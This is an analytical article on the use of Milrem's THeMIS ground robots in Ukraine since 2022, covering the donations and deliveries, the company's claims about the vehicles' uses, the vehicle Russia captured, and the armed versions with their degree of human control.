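# Milrem Robotics' THeMIS ground robots in Ukraine since 2022

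## The vehicle, the German donation and later deliveries

THeMIS (Tracked Hybrid Modular Infantry System) is an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) that Milrem Robotics makes in Tallinn, Estonia. A person usually steers it from a distance. Ukraine received its first one in 2022, some months after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Germany then paid for 14 more, half to carry wounded people and half to clear mines, and in 2025 the Netherlands agreed to fund a much larger fleet. The vehicles' record in Ukraine bears on how far machines can take over dangerous work from soldiers and how much of that work they do without a person at the controls.

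### Size, load and range

Development of the THeMIS began in 2013, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Milrem's UGV land-grab* (2026). Army Technology's *THeMIS Hybrid Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2025) reports that Milrem showed a prototype at a London arms fair in September 2015. The vehicle has two track units with a flat load deck between them. It measures roughly 2.5 by 2 metres and stands 1.2 metres high, according to Army Technology, which makes it shorter but wider than a small car. Rozouvan, in *Netherlands will partially fund Milrem's THeMIS UGVs for Ukraine*, gives a weight of 1,630 kg without payload and a top speed of 20 km/h. Nexithon Technologies puts the weight at 1,815 kg, but Rozouvan, writing for an established defence publisher, is the stronger source. Extra armour could account for the difference, though that is a guess.

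Published payloads range from 750 to 1,200 kg, largely because some are working loads and others are maximums. Army Technology, whose reporter toured the Tallinn factory in September 2025, gave 750 kg as the capacity of a single vehicle and 1,200 kg as the maximum. Rozouvan wrote that the THeMIS can carry "up to 1,000 kg". Neither source states the terrain or speed for which the higher figures apply. Because the vehicle has to cross mud and shell holes, 750 kg is the safer figure for planning, and the weight of any armour or mounted equipment presumably counts towards it.

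Rozouvan reports that THeMIS can run for up to 1.5 hours, while Nexithon Technologies gives a figure of 15 hours. The difference is probably due to the hybrid drive, which combines a diesel engine with batteries. The lower figure is plausible as the limit for quiet driving on batteries alone, and the higher one as the limit with the engine generating power. Overt Defense's *Ukraine To Receive Milrem THeMIS UGVs* reports that the mine-clearing version can work for 10 hours, which is consistent with this explanation.

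The control range is a tighter constraint. Rozouvan gives it as 1.5 km by line of sight, so the operator needs a clear radio path and has to stay fairly close to the vehicle. In June 2024 the defence publisher Janes described an evacuation THeMIS to which Milrem had added a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service, to lengthen the range and protect the operator. A Milrem spokesperson also said that Ukraine's vehicles now had an electronic warfare package, equipment that deals with the jamming and interception of radio signals. Seven months later, Santos (2025) reported in *Milrem Robotics reveals armed UGV to be supplied to Ukraine* that the longer control range was still being tested. Milrem also sells a kit for autonomous driving, but Army Technology described remote operation as the most common arrangement.

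"Modular" in the name refers to the deck, which can take different equipment for different jobs. Two versions are relevant to the German donation. The first is for casualty evacuation (CASEVAC), which means moving wounded people in a vehicle that is not a staffed ambulance. It carries stretchers and has room for cargo, so the same machine can bring supplies forward and take the wounded back. The second is for route clearance, which means finding and removing mines and other explosives so that a road or track becomes usable. The French company CNIM Systèmes Industriels supplies the clearance system, ROCUS, which Overt Defense describes as having a four-metre manipulator arm and optional ground-penetrating radar to look for buried objects.

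### Fourteen vehicles from Germany and one through a charity

Photographs of a THeMIS on its way to Ukraine appeared on social media at the beginning of September 2022. Stronell reported in *Ukraine conflict* that a Milrem spokesperson then confirmed the delivery of one vehicle, equipped for evacuation and supply, to a Ukrainian charity that the company did not name. Milrem apparently trained operators in Ukraine at the same time so that they could start using the vehicle quickly.

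The larger donation followed within three months. On 28 November 2022 Milrem and Krauss-Maffei Wegmann (KMW), a German maker of tanks and other armoured vehicles, announced a contract for 14 vehicles, paid for by the German defence ministry. KMW's *Milrem Robotics to deliver 14 THeMIS UGVs to Ukraine* (2022) scheduled seven evacuation vehicles for delivery by the end of that year and seven route-clearance vehicles with CNIM equipment for the second quarter of 2023. In the same release, KMW's chief executive, Ralf Ketzel, praised "the fast delivery of 14 THeMIS UGVs", although none of them had been delivered yet.

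The praise was fair, because Germany delivered the promised number of vehicles, in the promised versions and within both deadlines. Oryx (2022), a website that tracks military equipment, dates the delivery of the seven evacuation vehicles to December 2022 and the seven route-clearance vehicles to May 2023. Oryx updated its tally into 2023, drawing mostly on the German government's running list of military aid to Ukraine, which for security reasons gave dates only after a handover.

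Press reports support the second date. Ukrinform's *Germany hands over another military aid package to Ukraine* relayed an update to the German list that added seven THeMIS, and NV's *Germany sends Ukraine tank shells and tracked vehicles* (2023) dates that update to 1 June 2023. These reports and Oryx's tally all rely on the same government list, so they don't independently confirm the date. The press coverage also contains mistakes. NV described the vehicles as carrying anti-tank missiles, but the contract was for evacuation and mine clearance. Defence Industry Europe's *Milrem Robotics to supply six THeMIS UGVs to CNIM* places the seven mine-clearing vehicles in Ukraine in 2022, before the contract required their delivery and before Oryx records them.

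Later sources disagree on whether Ukraine had received 14 vehicles or 15, and the charity's vehicle accounts for the difference. In June 2024 Janes reported 14 deliveries to the Ukrainian armed forces, which matches the German contract. Gosselin-Malo (2024), in *Estonian military robot maker weighs production in Ukraine*, reported that Milrem had said in January of that year that it had delivered 15, which evidently includes the charity's vehicle. Fiorenza (2025), in *Ukraine conflict*, credited Germany with paying for all 15, but neither the KMW contract nor Oryx's tally contains a fifteenth German vehicle. Fiorenza, or the Milrem official who briefed the journalists, probably credited Germany with the whole total because it was the main donor. Fifteen is the number delivered, not the number still running, and Russia had captured one by September 2025.

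A further order for mine-clearing vehicles is less well documented. Defence Industry Europe reported that Milrem would supply six more to CNIM for Ukraine, when the total still stood at 15. On 18 June 2026, the two companies announced closer cooperation in a release carried by Joint Forces News, *Milrem Robotics and CNIM Systèmes Industriels Sign MoU* (2026), which described an additional batch for Ukraine as still only planned. If this is the same batch, the six vehicles had not yet arrived.

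### The plan to build in Ukraine

Milrem signed a cooperation agreement with Ukrainian companies at a defence-industry forum in Kyiv in December 2023, aiming to build the combat, engineering and evacuation versions of THeMIS in Ukraine.

Gosselin-Malo suggested that Milrem's ownership could be an obstacle to manufacturing in Ukraine, because a final decision would probably need Abu Dhabi's approval. EDGE Group, a defence conglomerate from the United Arab Emirates, had acquired a controlling interest in Milrem in February 2023. The Emirates professed neutrality in the war and kept close ties with Russia, whose president visited Abu Dhabi in the same month as the Kyiv agreement. Gosselin-Malo's inference was sensible but unconfirmed, as neither company immediately answered a request for comment.

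Emirati ownership has not stopped Milrem from supplying Ukraine. Germany's seven route-clearance vehicles arrived about three months after EDGE took control of the company, and the much larger Dutch order came two years later. A factory in Ukraine would have been a more visible commitment, and it is unclear whether EDGE ever objected to one.

At a conference in Farnborough, England, in January 2025, Milrem's director of industrial partnerships, Paul Clayton, said that the company intended to have 200 UGVs in Ukraine by the end of the year. According to Santos, a partnership plant in Ukraine would build them. Ukraine had received 15 by then and still had only those 15 in September. Milrem missed the target by a wide margin, as the next available count, from mid-2026, was only 70.

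The deliveries announced since then rely on Estonian and Dutch assembly. Only the fitting-out remains from the Ukrainian plan. Clayton told visiting journalists in September 2025 that Ukrainian firms would equip the new vehicles, Fiorenza reported. Milrem was also in talks with Ukraine's defence ministry about joining DOT-Chain Defence, a digital marketplace where 12 front-line brigades could choose equipment and pay with government money, according to Army Technology. A listing there would help show how many Ukrainian units would pick a THeMIS if they could spend the money on something else, which is hard to tell because almost all the vehicles so far have been gifts from foreign governments.

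Milrem has kept pursuing local production in other countries. According to Nexithon Technologies, in October 2026 it agreed a framework with Hanwha Defence Australia to build and maintain THeMIS for Australia and New Zealand, and signed a memorandum with the Chugach Alaska Corporation to explore production in the United States.

### The Dutch order

On 3 September 2025 Milrem Robotics (2025) announced its largest delivery to Ukraine yet, a donation from a European government it did not name. During the factory tour on 22 September, Clayton declined to give an exact number but indicated that the donation was more than 100 vehicles, mainly for logistics. Army Technology reported that the order would take 12 to 18 months, with the first deliveries before the end of 2025. Its reporter saw tens of vehicles lined up, seemingly ready to ship. Milrem put its capacity at up to 500 vehicles a year,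 which also has to cover other countries' orders.

Milrem planned to equip the new vehicles with new radio packs and "soft armour" from a British supplier, meant to withstand fragments from 155 mm artillery shells. According to Fiorenza, Clayton said the company would also retrofit both to the vehicles already in Ukraine.

The donor was publicly identified on 6 October, when the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, attended a signing ceremony in Born, in the Netherlands. In a release reproduced in Joint Forces News' *Over 150 Milrem THeMIS UGVs for Ukraine* (2025), Milrem promised over 150 vehicles and said the Netherlands was funding and coordinating the donation. Rozouvan wrote that the Dutch were funding it "in part", which would imply a second payer, but did not identify one. The Dutch company VDL Defentec was to assemble a "significant portion" of the vehicles at Born. Overt Defense's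 *Milrem Robotics to Deliver Over 150 THeMIS Unmanned Ground Vehicles to Ukraine* (2025) noted that neither Milrem nor the Dutch authorities had disclosed a delivery schedule or the versions they would send. Army Recognition's *Netherlands expands Ukraine's reactivity with more than 150 new THeMIS UGVs* (2025) reported that the programme would run through 2026.

The Born line opened on 3 June 2026, eight months after the ceremony. That day, Milrem and VDL Defentec handed the first Dutch-built vehicles to the Dutch government for later delivery to Ukraine, according to the release in Joint Forces News' *Milrem and VDL Defentec THeMIS for Ukraine* (2026).

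Sprenger (2026), covering the opening in *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*, wrote that the Netherlands had pledged more than 100 vehicles, while the October release had promised more than 150. No source reports a reduction. The lower number may be a looser figure for the same order, which Clayton had also put at "more than 100" before the exact figure came out, or it may cover only the vehicles that Born will assemble.

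Shephard Media's *Milrem outlines plans for Havoc and Vector*, an undated article online by 12 June 2026, appears to give the latest count of vehicles delivered to Ukraine. It reports 70 delivered and a company forecast of 150 by the end of 2026. Two of the 70 are believed to be out of service. If 70 is the total since 2022, about 55 had arrived since the previous autumn. The Dutch production line in Born had only just produced its first vehicle, so most of those 55 must have come from elsewhere, presumably Tallinn.

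The forecast total of 150 vehicles at the end of 2026 would also leave the Dutch order unfinished, since more than 150 Dutch-funded vehicles on top of the first 15 would make at least 166. That would still fit the original window of 12 to 18 months, which runs to about March 2027. Reaching 150 meant sending about 80 vehicles in a little over six months, or about 12 a month, compared with perhaps seven to ten a month before. Milrem's stated capacity would allow this. According to a company official cited by Shephard Media, 90% of the vehicles bound for Ukraine are the basic cargo and evacuation version, which Ukrainian forces can adapt to other work.

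## What Milrem says the vehicles do in Ukraine

Most public information about what THeMIS does in Ukraine comes from Milrem. The fullest account is a press release of 11 January 2024, reproduced in Joint Forces News' *Milrem THeMIS UGV With Ukrainian Forces* (2024). In it Jüri Pajuste, the reserve captain in charge of Milrem's Ukrainian programme, described four uses that he said the vehicles' users had reported to the company: clearing anti-tank mines and unexploded ordnance, carrying supplies, carrying anti-tank mines for engineers laying minefields, and replacing trucks in the muddy season.

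Milrem gave no unit, place, date or count for any of the four claims, and no Ukrainian user seems to have confirmed any of them publicly. Milrem said that the units and locations were classified, which is a fair reason to omit them but doesn't explain the lack of totals, which Ukrainian units do publish. NC13, a unit that attacks with ground robots, reported more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). Milrem could have said how many mines its vehicles had cleared without revealing where, although it may not have had the figures.

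The press coverage did not confirm Milrem's claims. Militarnyi's *Milrem Robotics discussed the use of their drones in Ukraine* and Shephard's *THeMIS UGVs successful in Ukraine as local development approaches* both repeated Pajuste's statements, and Shephard's headline presented them as fact. Gosselin-Malo was more careful and wrote that executives "claim" the vehicles perform well. Sprenger reported in June 2026 that soldiers found THeMIS reliable and effective, but the source was again Milrem.

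### Mines, supplies and mud

The mine-clearing claim is plausible because Germany paid for seven vehicles with the right equipment. Milrem explained the advantage of using a robot in Calibre Defence's *How MILREM is Redefining Tactical Autonomy with Next-Gen UGVs*, a sponsored article from late 2025 that the company wrote. Russian troops often surround an anti-tank mine with smaller mines that kill the people who come to remove it, so it makes sense to send a machine first. The article gives no figure for the ground cleared. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, credits a Ukrainian robot, the Zmiy, with clearing 7,000 square metres a day.

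Supply is probably the vehicles' main job. In September 2025 Milrem's Paul Clayton told journalists that Ukraine used THeMIS mainly for support and cargo, including ammunition, and also for engineering work, Fiorenza reported. According to the sponsored article, soldiers have loaded vehicles to the 1,200 kg maximum with timber for bunkers, and THeMIS has logged "thousands of hours" on supply missions. That total is modest for the eight cargo vehicles Ukraine had from the end of 2022 until new deliveries began in late 2025. Two thousand hours would average less than two hours a week per vehicle, and nine thousand about eight.

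The third use is carrying mines for engineers, an ordinary cargo job. A common Soviet-designed anti-tank mine weighs about 10 kg, so a vehicle that can carry 750 kg could take around 70 of them and would save soldiers many trips on foot.

Milrem's claim about mud grew stronger. In January 2024 Pajuste said only that THeMIS "can act as a re-supply vehicle" when heavy trucks get stuck. By late 2025 Milrem was writing that trucks and tanks had become inoperable while THeMIS kept going. The earlier claim is plausible, since a light vehicle on wide tracks sinks less than a loaded truck. But mud can stop ground robots too. Forces News' *The age of autonomous combat robots arrives with THeMIS uncrewed ground vehicle* reports that the only two UGVs lost in a robotic assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 got stuck in boggy ground, but it does not identify their type.

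### Casualty evacuation

Evacuation was the first purpose of the donation. Pajuste explained Milrem's reasoning in Overt Defense's *Milrem Confirms Delivery Of THeMIS Robot To Ukraine* (2022). Several people usually have to carry a stretcher and the medical equipment, he said, but one person can operate a UGV that holds several wounded, which frees the others to help more people. In the January 2024 release, he added that soldiers who evacuate casualties immediately become targets, while a robot's operator can stay at a safe distance.

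Evacuating wounded soldiers is dangerous. In the Ministry of Strategic Industries of Ukraine's *Robotic systems and armoured vehicles* (2024), Alina Mikhailova, head of the medical service of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, described sending four soldiers to fetch one seriously wounded man near Bakhmut. Russian troops fired on them after five minutes, leaving the battalion with five wounded to evacuate. The evacuation should have taken 30 to 40 minutes but took about two and a half hours.

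It is doubtful that UGVs save labour. According to a Euromaidan Press summary of a *Forbes* article, one UGV often needs a driver, a weapon operator and a team flying a drone to watch for threats. The journalist David Hambling counted "four people plus a load of hardware to replace one soldier". An evacuation vehicle doesn't need the weapon operator, but one mission reportedly took more than 50 people to bring out three wounded. Someone also has to load any casualty who can't climb on. The better argument for robots is that most of the people involved can stay further from the fighting, even if just as many are needed.

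There seems to be no public record of a THeMIS evacuating a real casualty in Ukraine. A photograph in *Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Becoming Battlefield Platforms* (Kohanets, 2026) shows one carrying a "wounded fighter", but the caption describes field tests by the Hospitallers, a volunteer medical battalion. Former president Petro Poroshenko had said in 2022 that the Hospitallers would operate the first vehicle. According to UNITED24 Media, a photograph evidently of the same tests was taken in Kyiv on 8 September 2022, by which time the front was far from the city.

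Milrem's accounts are inconsistent. The January 2024 release listed demining, route clearance and resupply as current uses and discussed evacuation only in general terms. Five months later, Savage (2024), in *Eurosatory 2024*, listed the same three uses for the evacuation version. Shephard's *Extra punch to be added to THeMIS UGV*, from early 2025, described logistics and evacuation as the main roles. The sponsored article later referred to "complex casualty evacuation missions" without specifying who carried them out, when, or how many people they evacuated.

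Evacuations by other robots are much better documented. Soldier's *Robot rescue* retells a Ukrainian battalion's account of a six-hour mission by a Maul, a robot with an armoured compartment for the patient. A mine blew off one of its wheels on the way out. The wounded man climbed in, and the armour protected him from direct drone hits on the way back. Army Recognition describes the Khartiia Brigade using a robot called Tarhan to bring a wounded soldier across 12 km of contested ground, but mentions THeMIS only as one of the models Ukraine has received.

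A few THeMIS evacuations could easily have gone unreported, although Milrem has not described one in over three years. Ukraine had only eight suitable vehicles for most of that period, and evacuation may be a small part of what such vehicles do. An Azov Brigade officer with the call sign Junker said in 24 Канал's *Через год мы не узнаем НРК* (2026), a Russian-language interview, that 99% of his robot unit's work was logistics.

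### Size and survival

Pajuste also said in January 2024 that the vehicle's small size and low height made it hard for the enemy to spot and had helped it survive. In September 2025 Clayton told Army Technology that "a vehicle this size is seen as a high priority for the enemy" because of FPV drones, which are cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, often straight into a target.

Both statements may have been reasonable when the men made them. THeMIS is small next to a truck, and its low height helps it hide from soldiers on the ground, but helps much less against a drone looking down on a deck of about five square metres. Junker said in June 2026 that Russian forces used to pay less attention to ground robots. His unit now works mainly at night and in bad weather. At its top speed of 20 km/h, a THeMIS would need half an hour to cross 10 km of ground under drone surveillance, and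 longer over mud.

Shephard Media reported on 5 March 2026 that an FPV drone had destroyed one of the two THeMIS believed to be out of service. The other is presumably the one that Russia captured. Two losses from 70 deliveries is a low rate, but most of the 70 had been in Ukraine for only a few months. If both came from the first 15, the rate is about one in eight over roughly three years. Even that would be good if the vehicles made regular trips to the front, but unremarkable if they mostly stayed behind it, and it is impossible to tell which they did without a count of missions.

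### What Milrem changed

Milrem had already tested THeMIS in Mali, where French-led forces were fighting insurgents in the desert. In Ukraine, the vehicles faced mud, forests, towns and heavy jamming. In dev.ua's *Estonian Milrem Robotics has adapted its NRCs for Ukraine*, Mykyta Makushyn, the head of Milrem's Ukrainian office, listed three changes: a longer control range, preparation for winter and better resistance to electronic warfare.

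The original control range of about 1.5 km was a serious weakness. Kohanets describes a zone 10 to 15 km deep in some sectors where FPV drones make it very hard to move ordinary vehicles. An operator 1.5 km behind a THeMIS near the front would be inside that zone. The Starlink terminal was meant to let the operator stay outside it. When Milrem wrote in late 2025 that satellite control had worked over hundreds of kilometres, it attributed the demonstration to "another Milrem customer", not to Ukraine. Ukrainian units commonly fit Starlink to their robots themselves, but the Modern War Institute reports that slow connections can leave operators with poor video.

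Henrik Kotkas, Milrem's chief product officer, told Forces News in about spring 2025 that electronic warfare was the biggest threat to THeMIS. Jamming drowns out the control signal with noise, so the vehicle stops responding. Kotkas said Milrem had lost vehicles only to direct attack, never because it lost control of them. The sponsored article attributes this partly to encryption, but encryption stops an enemy from reading or faking commands and does little against noise. Kotkas's claim also covers only lost vehicles, and Milrem has not said how often, if ever, jamming has halted a vehicle and ruined its mission without causing its loss.

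Makushyn did not explain the winter preparation. Cold weakens batteries and thickens diesel fuel, which are problems for a hybrid vehicle that Milrem had previously sent to the desert. The added soft armour, meant to protect against shell fragments, may also help against drones that explode nearby, but many FPV drones carry warheads that can pierce much heavier armour. Clayton said Milrem was working with partners on defences against drones.

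The company also tried to make the vehicle easier to use. Novyny.LIVE's *UGVs in war*, based on a column by Makushyn, mentions an adapted interface, Ukrainian-language manuals, training and servicing. Milrem sends engineers to Ukraine to help repair damaged vehicles and teach soldiers to maintain them, according to Forces News. These measures are sensible, given that Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) found many units receiving their first ground robots with little idea of how to use them.

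### Operators' opinions and the price

Ukrainian operators have said very little about THeMIS by name. The clearest sign of a particular unit using one is a video from the 60th Mechanized Brigade, which Auto24's *Роботы выходят на дежурство в ПВО* (June 2026) described. Auto24 identified the vehicle from the Milrem logo. The brigade was training with an anti-drone gun, so the video doesn't confirm the supply or evacuation claims.

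Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that foreign robots were "highly expensive, utterly useless". They complained of antennas shaking loose, radio controls failing when a friendly drone flew nearby, and a safety cut-off that driving could trigger. None of them named THeMIS, and Ukraine uses several other foreign models. The soldiers also said they had to modify almost every robot they received, including Ukrainian ones.

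Another critic is a commander with the call sign Makar, whom Tucha identifies as Mykola Zinkevych of NC13. In January 2026 he said that Ukrainian robots costing $10,000 outperformed Western ones costing $400,000, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Battle-tested Ukrainian robots outshine costly Western tech* (2026). His opinion deserves some weight because he worked on supply and evacuation robots for about a year before moving to attack missions. But he did not name THeMIS either, and his unit now drives robots full of explosives into Russian dugouts, a job that favors cheap machines.

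No unit price for THeMIS seems to be public, but prices for some Ukrainian ground robots are. UNITED24's *TerMIT Robots, Fundraised Together With Glovo, Are Heading to the Frontlines* (2025) reports that donations of about 2.93 million hryvnias bought five TerMIT supply and evacuation robots, or about 585,000 hryvnias (roughly $14,000) each. The Modern War Institute puts the price of the Zmiy mine-clearing robot at about $20,000.

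If a THeMIS did cost $400,000, it would be 40 times the price of a $10,000 robot. It can carry 750 kg, nearly four times the 200 kg or so that the Modern War Institute gives as the most that robots in Zinkevych's brigade deliver on one mission. It would therefore have to survive about ten times as many trips to move supplies as cheaply. Makushyn points out that units also pay for training, spare parts and communications on top of the purchase price, but this is true of Ukrainian robots too.

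Larger robots can carry long timbers or several stretchers at once, which smaller ones can't. Junker's unit uses a large drone to bring cargo to a hub, then small ones to supply individual positions. A THeMIS could suit the first leg, where the load is bigger and the front is further away.

### "Combat-proven" and the requests for more

Milrem Robotics advertises THeMIS as "cost-effective and combat-proven" and says that 19 countries have it in service or in robotics programmes. Sales interest has continued, and Hanwha's Australian subsidiary had bought a THeMIS by October 2026, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Hanwha and Milrem Robotics to cooperate on UGVs* (2026). "Combat-proven" is a valuable label for a company that sells to armies with no recent experience of a major war. It is accurate if it means that soldiers have used the vehicle in a war, but Milrem would need mission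 and loss figures to show that the vehicle did well there. It would need a price to support "cost-effective".

Ukraine's requests for more vehicles are better evidence than the slogan, though Milrem is the source for both. Makushyn told dev.ua that the defence ministry asked for 14 more as soon as the first one arrived in August 2022, and for another 110 in 2024. The 2024 request is stronger evidence because Ukraine had by then been using the vehicles for at least a year, whereas the first came before it had much experience with them. The 2024 request was entirely for the cargo and evacuation version, which suggests that the ministry found carrying things more useful than clearing mines, or had cheaper ways to clear them.

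But the ministry was asking for donations. In May 2024 one of its officials, Valentyna Obolentseva, said that Ukraine could not buy robotic systems from the state budget and needed its partners' support. She was speaking at a demonstration where the government showed foreign representatives seven Ukrainian-made ground robots and asked them to pay for those as well. A country that relies on donations has good reason to accept any robot that works reasonably well. The request for 110 is therefore decent evidence that THeMIS was useful to Ukraine, but only weak evidence that Ukraine would have chosen it over cheaper robots with its own money.

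## The captured vehicle and the armed versions

The best evidence that a THeMIS worked close to the front comes from photographs that Russian Telegram channels published in May 2024. They show a badly damaged vehicle that Russian troops had apparently captured. Armed versions have since appeared in Ukraine, but so far only in trials and training.

### The reward and the capture

The Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies (CAST), a defence-industry think tank in Moscow, had wanted a THeMIS since the first delivery. C4ISRNET (2024) reported that in 2022 CAST offered 1 million roubles, about $11,000 at the 2024 exchange rate, to any Russian soldier who captured one, and that it doubled the sum in February 2024. CAST's director, Ruslan Pukhov, said he had coordinated the original offer with "the relevant structures", according to TASS's *Captured THeMIS robot may help Russian Armed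 Forces penetrate Ukrainian positions*. He did not name them, but the phrase suggests some official interest.

The doubling is weak evidence that Russia valued the vehicle more highly. Pukhov told a state news agency that he was responding to Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which had just linked his think tank to Russian intelligence. Raising the reward for an Estonian robot was an easy way to retaliate. Milrem's communications director, Gert Hankewitz, joked on LinkedIn that CAST was "doing marketing for me", C4ISRNET reported. Russian hostility to the company later escalated. In September 2026, Estonia announced that Russia's special services had ordered an arson attack on Milrem the month before (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia ordered arson attack on Estonian military robot-maker supplying Ukraine, Estonia confirms*).

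Federico Borsari, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, told C4ISRNET that the vehicle in the photographs "very much resembles" a THeMIS, and pointed to part of a printed Ukrainian flag visible on its upper right front corner. It is hard to see where else Russia would have found a THeMIS to photograph, though anyone could have added the flag. A Milrem spokesman said only that the company was aware of the images.

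Milrem's Paul Clayton removed most of the remaining doubt during the factory tour in September 2025. According to Fiorenza, he said that Russia had captured one vehicle, which battle damage had stripped of equipment. This was almost certainly the same vehicle.

Nobody seems to have explained publicly how Russia captured the THeMIS. Altair's *Rosjanie zdobyli pierwszego THeMISa* (2024), a Polish report from the week after the photographs appeared, described the circumstances as unknown. The vehicle may have been hit or broken down during a mission, or Russian troops may have overrun the place where it was parked. Either way, it was close enough to the front for them to reach it. Milrem's own accounts of supply runs do not establish that any particular vehicle was that close.

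Borsari did not consider the technology especially sensitive. He thought the sensors and the equipment for encrypting communications would interest Russia most, because engineers could use them to design countermeasures or improve Russian robots. He saw a more urgent danger in any data still stored on board, which might help Russia break into Ukrainian communications or find the operators and strike them. TASS repeated his remarks under a headline about penetrating Ukrainian positions, a subject he had not mentioned.

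If Clayton's description is right, Russia probably learned less than Borsari feared, though Clayton had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Pukhov told TASS that CAST would pay only for a vehicle that was not badly damaged and was fit for examination. The vehicle in the photographs probably didn't meet those conditions, and there seems to be no report that anyone collected the money.

### What one loss says about survival

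Ukraine had received 15 vehicles by the time of the capture, so the loss was about 7% of the fleet. Going by the delivery dates, those vehicles had spent a combined total of about 18 years in Ukraine. The risk per trip can't be estimated without a count of missions, though one known loss in that time seems low given how widely drones target moving vehicles in this war.

A single loss is also too little data for a reliable estimate of the loss rate. Even if it was the only one, the standard 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true loss rates consistent with the result, runs from under 1% to about 32%, or about one vehicle in three over the same period.

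The captured THeMIS may not have been the only one lost by May 2024. The public learned of this loss because Russian troops had the wreck and wanted to show it off. If a drone had crippled a THeMIS on the Ukrainian side of the line and soldiers had towed it away for spare parts, there might be no photograph. The only later loss on public record seems to be the vehicle destroyed by an FPV drone, which Shephard Media reported in March 2026.

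Because THeMIS carries no driver, Russia got a damaged machine and perhaps some data, but nobody to kill or take prisoner.

### The grenade launcher

The vehicles Germany had paid for were unarmed, although Milrem had offered weapons for THeMIS for years. Its website listed machine guns, a 30 mm cannon, anti-tank missiles and launchers for up to six exploding drones, according to TASS. An armed THeMIS with a 12.7 mm weapon mount had also taken part in a NATO exercise in Estonia, according to Rovery's *THeMIS UGV deployed in 'Spring Storm' with deFNder RWS*. Shephard's *Armed UGVs make an impact and become a mature reality*, from November 2026, calls armed ground robots "a glamour item" at exhibitions but notes that few successful purchases followed.

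Milrem announced the first armed THeMIS for Ukraine at the Farnborough conference in January 2025. Santos (2025), in *IAV 2025*, reported that Clayton expected tests with a grenade launcher to finish in February. Shephard wrote from the same conference that Milrem would fit the launcher in February and hold trials afterwards. Shephard's version fits later events better, because Milrem did not report any firing in Ukraine until August.

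Clayton also said that Ukrainian troops had used unarmed UGVs to imitate the signals of a command post, so that Russia would fire Iskander ballistic missiles at them and reveal its launch sites. Santos does not report whether any of these decoys was a THeMIS.

On 12 August 2025 Milrem announced that it had mounted the Buria, a remote weapon station made by the Ukrainian company Frontline, on a THeMIS and fired it in Ukraine. A remote weapon station is a powered gun mount that a person aims and fires from a distance. The Buria carries a Mk 19, an American 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. In a release carried by EDR Magazine, *Milrem Robotics and Frontline integrate THeMIS UGV and Buria RWS* (2025), Milrem reported accurate fire at up to 1,100 metres.

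Frontline claimed slightly more, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Buria Turret Mounted on THeMIS Tracked Drone* (2025) gave the distance as over 1,100 metres. Both figures are within a Mk 19's normal range of about 1,500 metres against a single target. The trial therefore suggests that a THeMIS, which weighs 1.6 tonnes, is steady enough to fire a weapon with a strong recoil. Neither company appears to have published how many grenades it fired or how many hit.

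The firing was part of a training programme for turret instructors, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian turret "Burya" successfully integrated into Estonian unmanned complex THeMIS* (2025), which relied on a Frontline release. It therefore probably took place at a firing range, though Milrem's phrase for the setting, "operationally relevant conditions", could be mistaken for combat. Frontline planned further tests of combat readiness, so it did not yet regard the combination of turret and robot as proven.

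Some of the coverage, though accurate, makes the armed THeMIS sound more experienced than it was. Military units had used the Buria turret since January 2025, but that record does not cover its use on THeMIS. Militarnyi described THeMIS as the first robot of its class that Ukraine had deployed for "combat missions", but the missions Milrem had described up to then were supply and engineering work in a war zone. No public report seems to show an armed THeMIS firing at Russian troops. By contrast, NC13, the Ukrainian robot unit, told Tucha that it had held a position for 45 days with a single robot carrying a machine gun.

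A person fires the Buria. According to Militarnyi, the operator sits at a control panel or laptop and either marks a point on a map or types in coordinates. *Grenade launcher RWS integrated onto THeMIS UGV for Ukraine* (Barton, 2025) explains that a drone can help find the target and that the turret works with Kropyva, a Ukrainian combat-control system. The machine can therefore do much of the aiming, while the operator still chooses what to hit. Neither company claimed that the Buria was capable of autonomous engagement, in which the machine would select the target and fire without a person approving the shot.

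It is less clear how far away the operator can be. Barton reports that Frontline's own controls for the Buria use a video cable and work from up to 100 metres. That may be enough for a launcher on a tripod in a trench, but any fire aimed at an armed robot would endanger an operator 100 metres away. Milrem wrote that the trial kept operators "safely out of harm's way", which implies that the commands went over the vehicle's longer-range link, though neither company confirmed this.

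The vehicle's control range has apparently grown. It was still 1.5 km in August 2025, but Barton (2026), in *Eurosatory 2026*, gives it as 10 km. If the new range holds under jamming and over broken ground, the operator of an armed THeMIS at the front could sit near the rear edge of the zone where FPV drones are most dangerous.

In September 2025, Clayton cited the Buria as an example of the equipment Ukrainian companies would fit to the new vehicles, Fiorenza reported. He gave no number. Armed vehicles are probably a small minority, since 90% of those bound for Ukraine are the basic cargo version. However, Ukrainian units could add weapons after delivery.

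### Weapons against drones

In June 2026, the 60th Mechanised Brigade posted a Facebook video of a ground robot with an anti-drone gun. The brigade did not name the model, but Auto24 used the Milrem logo to identify it, probably correctly, as a THeMIS.

The video in Auto24's story shows a practice engagement of an aerial target. The headline was about robots going on duty in air defence, but the reporter thought, from the crew's unhurried pace, that the footage came from a training ground or another site behind the front. The video is good evidence that a Ukrainian brigade had the system and was learning to use it, but not that the system has shot down a Russian drone.

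It is uncertain whether an operator or the system itself decides to fire. Auto24 wrote that the system can automatically detect, track and destroy targets, which would mean autonomous engagement if taken literally. In the same sentence, it wrote that the system reduces the load on operators, so people evidently still have some part in the process. The article does not attribute the claim to the brigade or the manufacturer, and it doesn't explain whether someone has to approve each shot.

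Another Ukrainian anti-drone turret divides the work between machine and operator more clearly. The turret finds a drone, follows it and calculates its path without help, and the operator then presses a button to confirm the engagement, according to *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Unlike the armed THeMIS, this turret has a reported combat record, beginning with Ukraine's K-2 Brigade. The 60th Brigade's weapon may well work the same way, since a journalist could easily shorten "destroys at the press of a button" to "destroys automatically".

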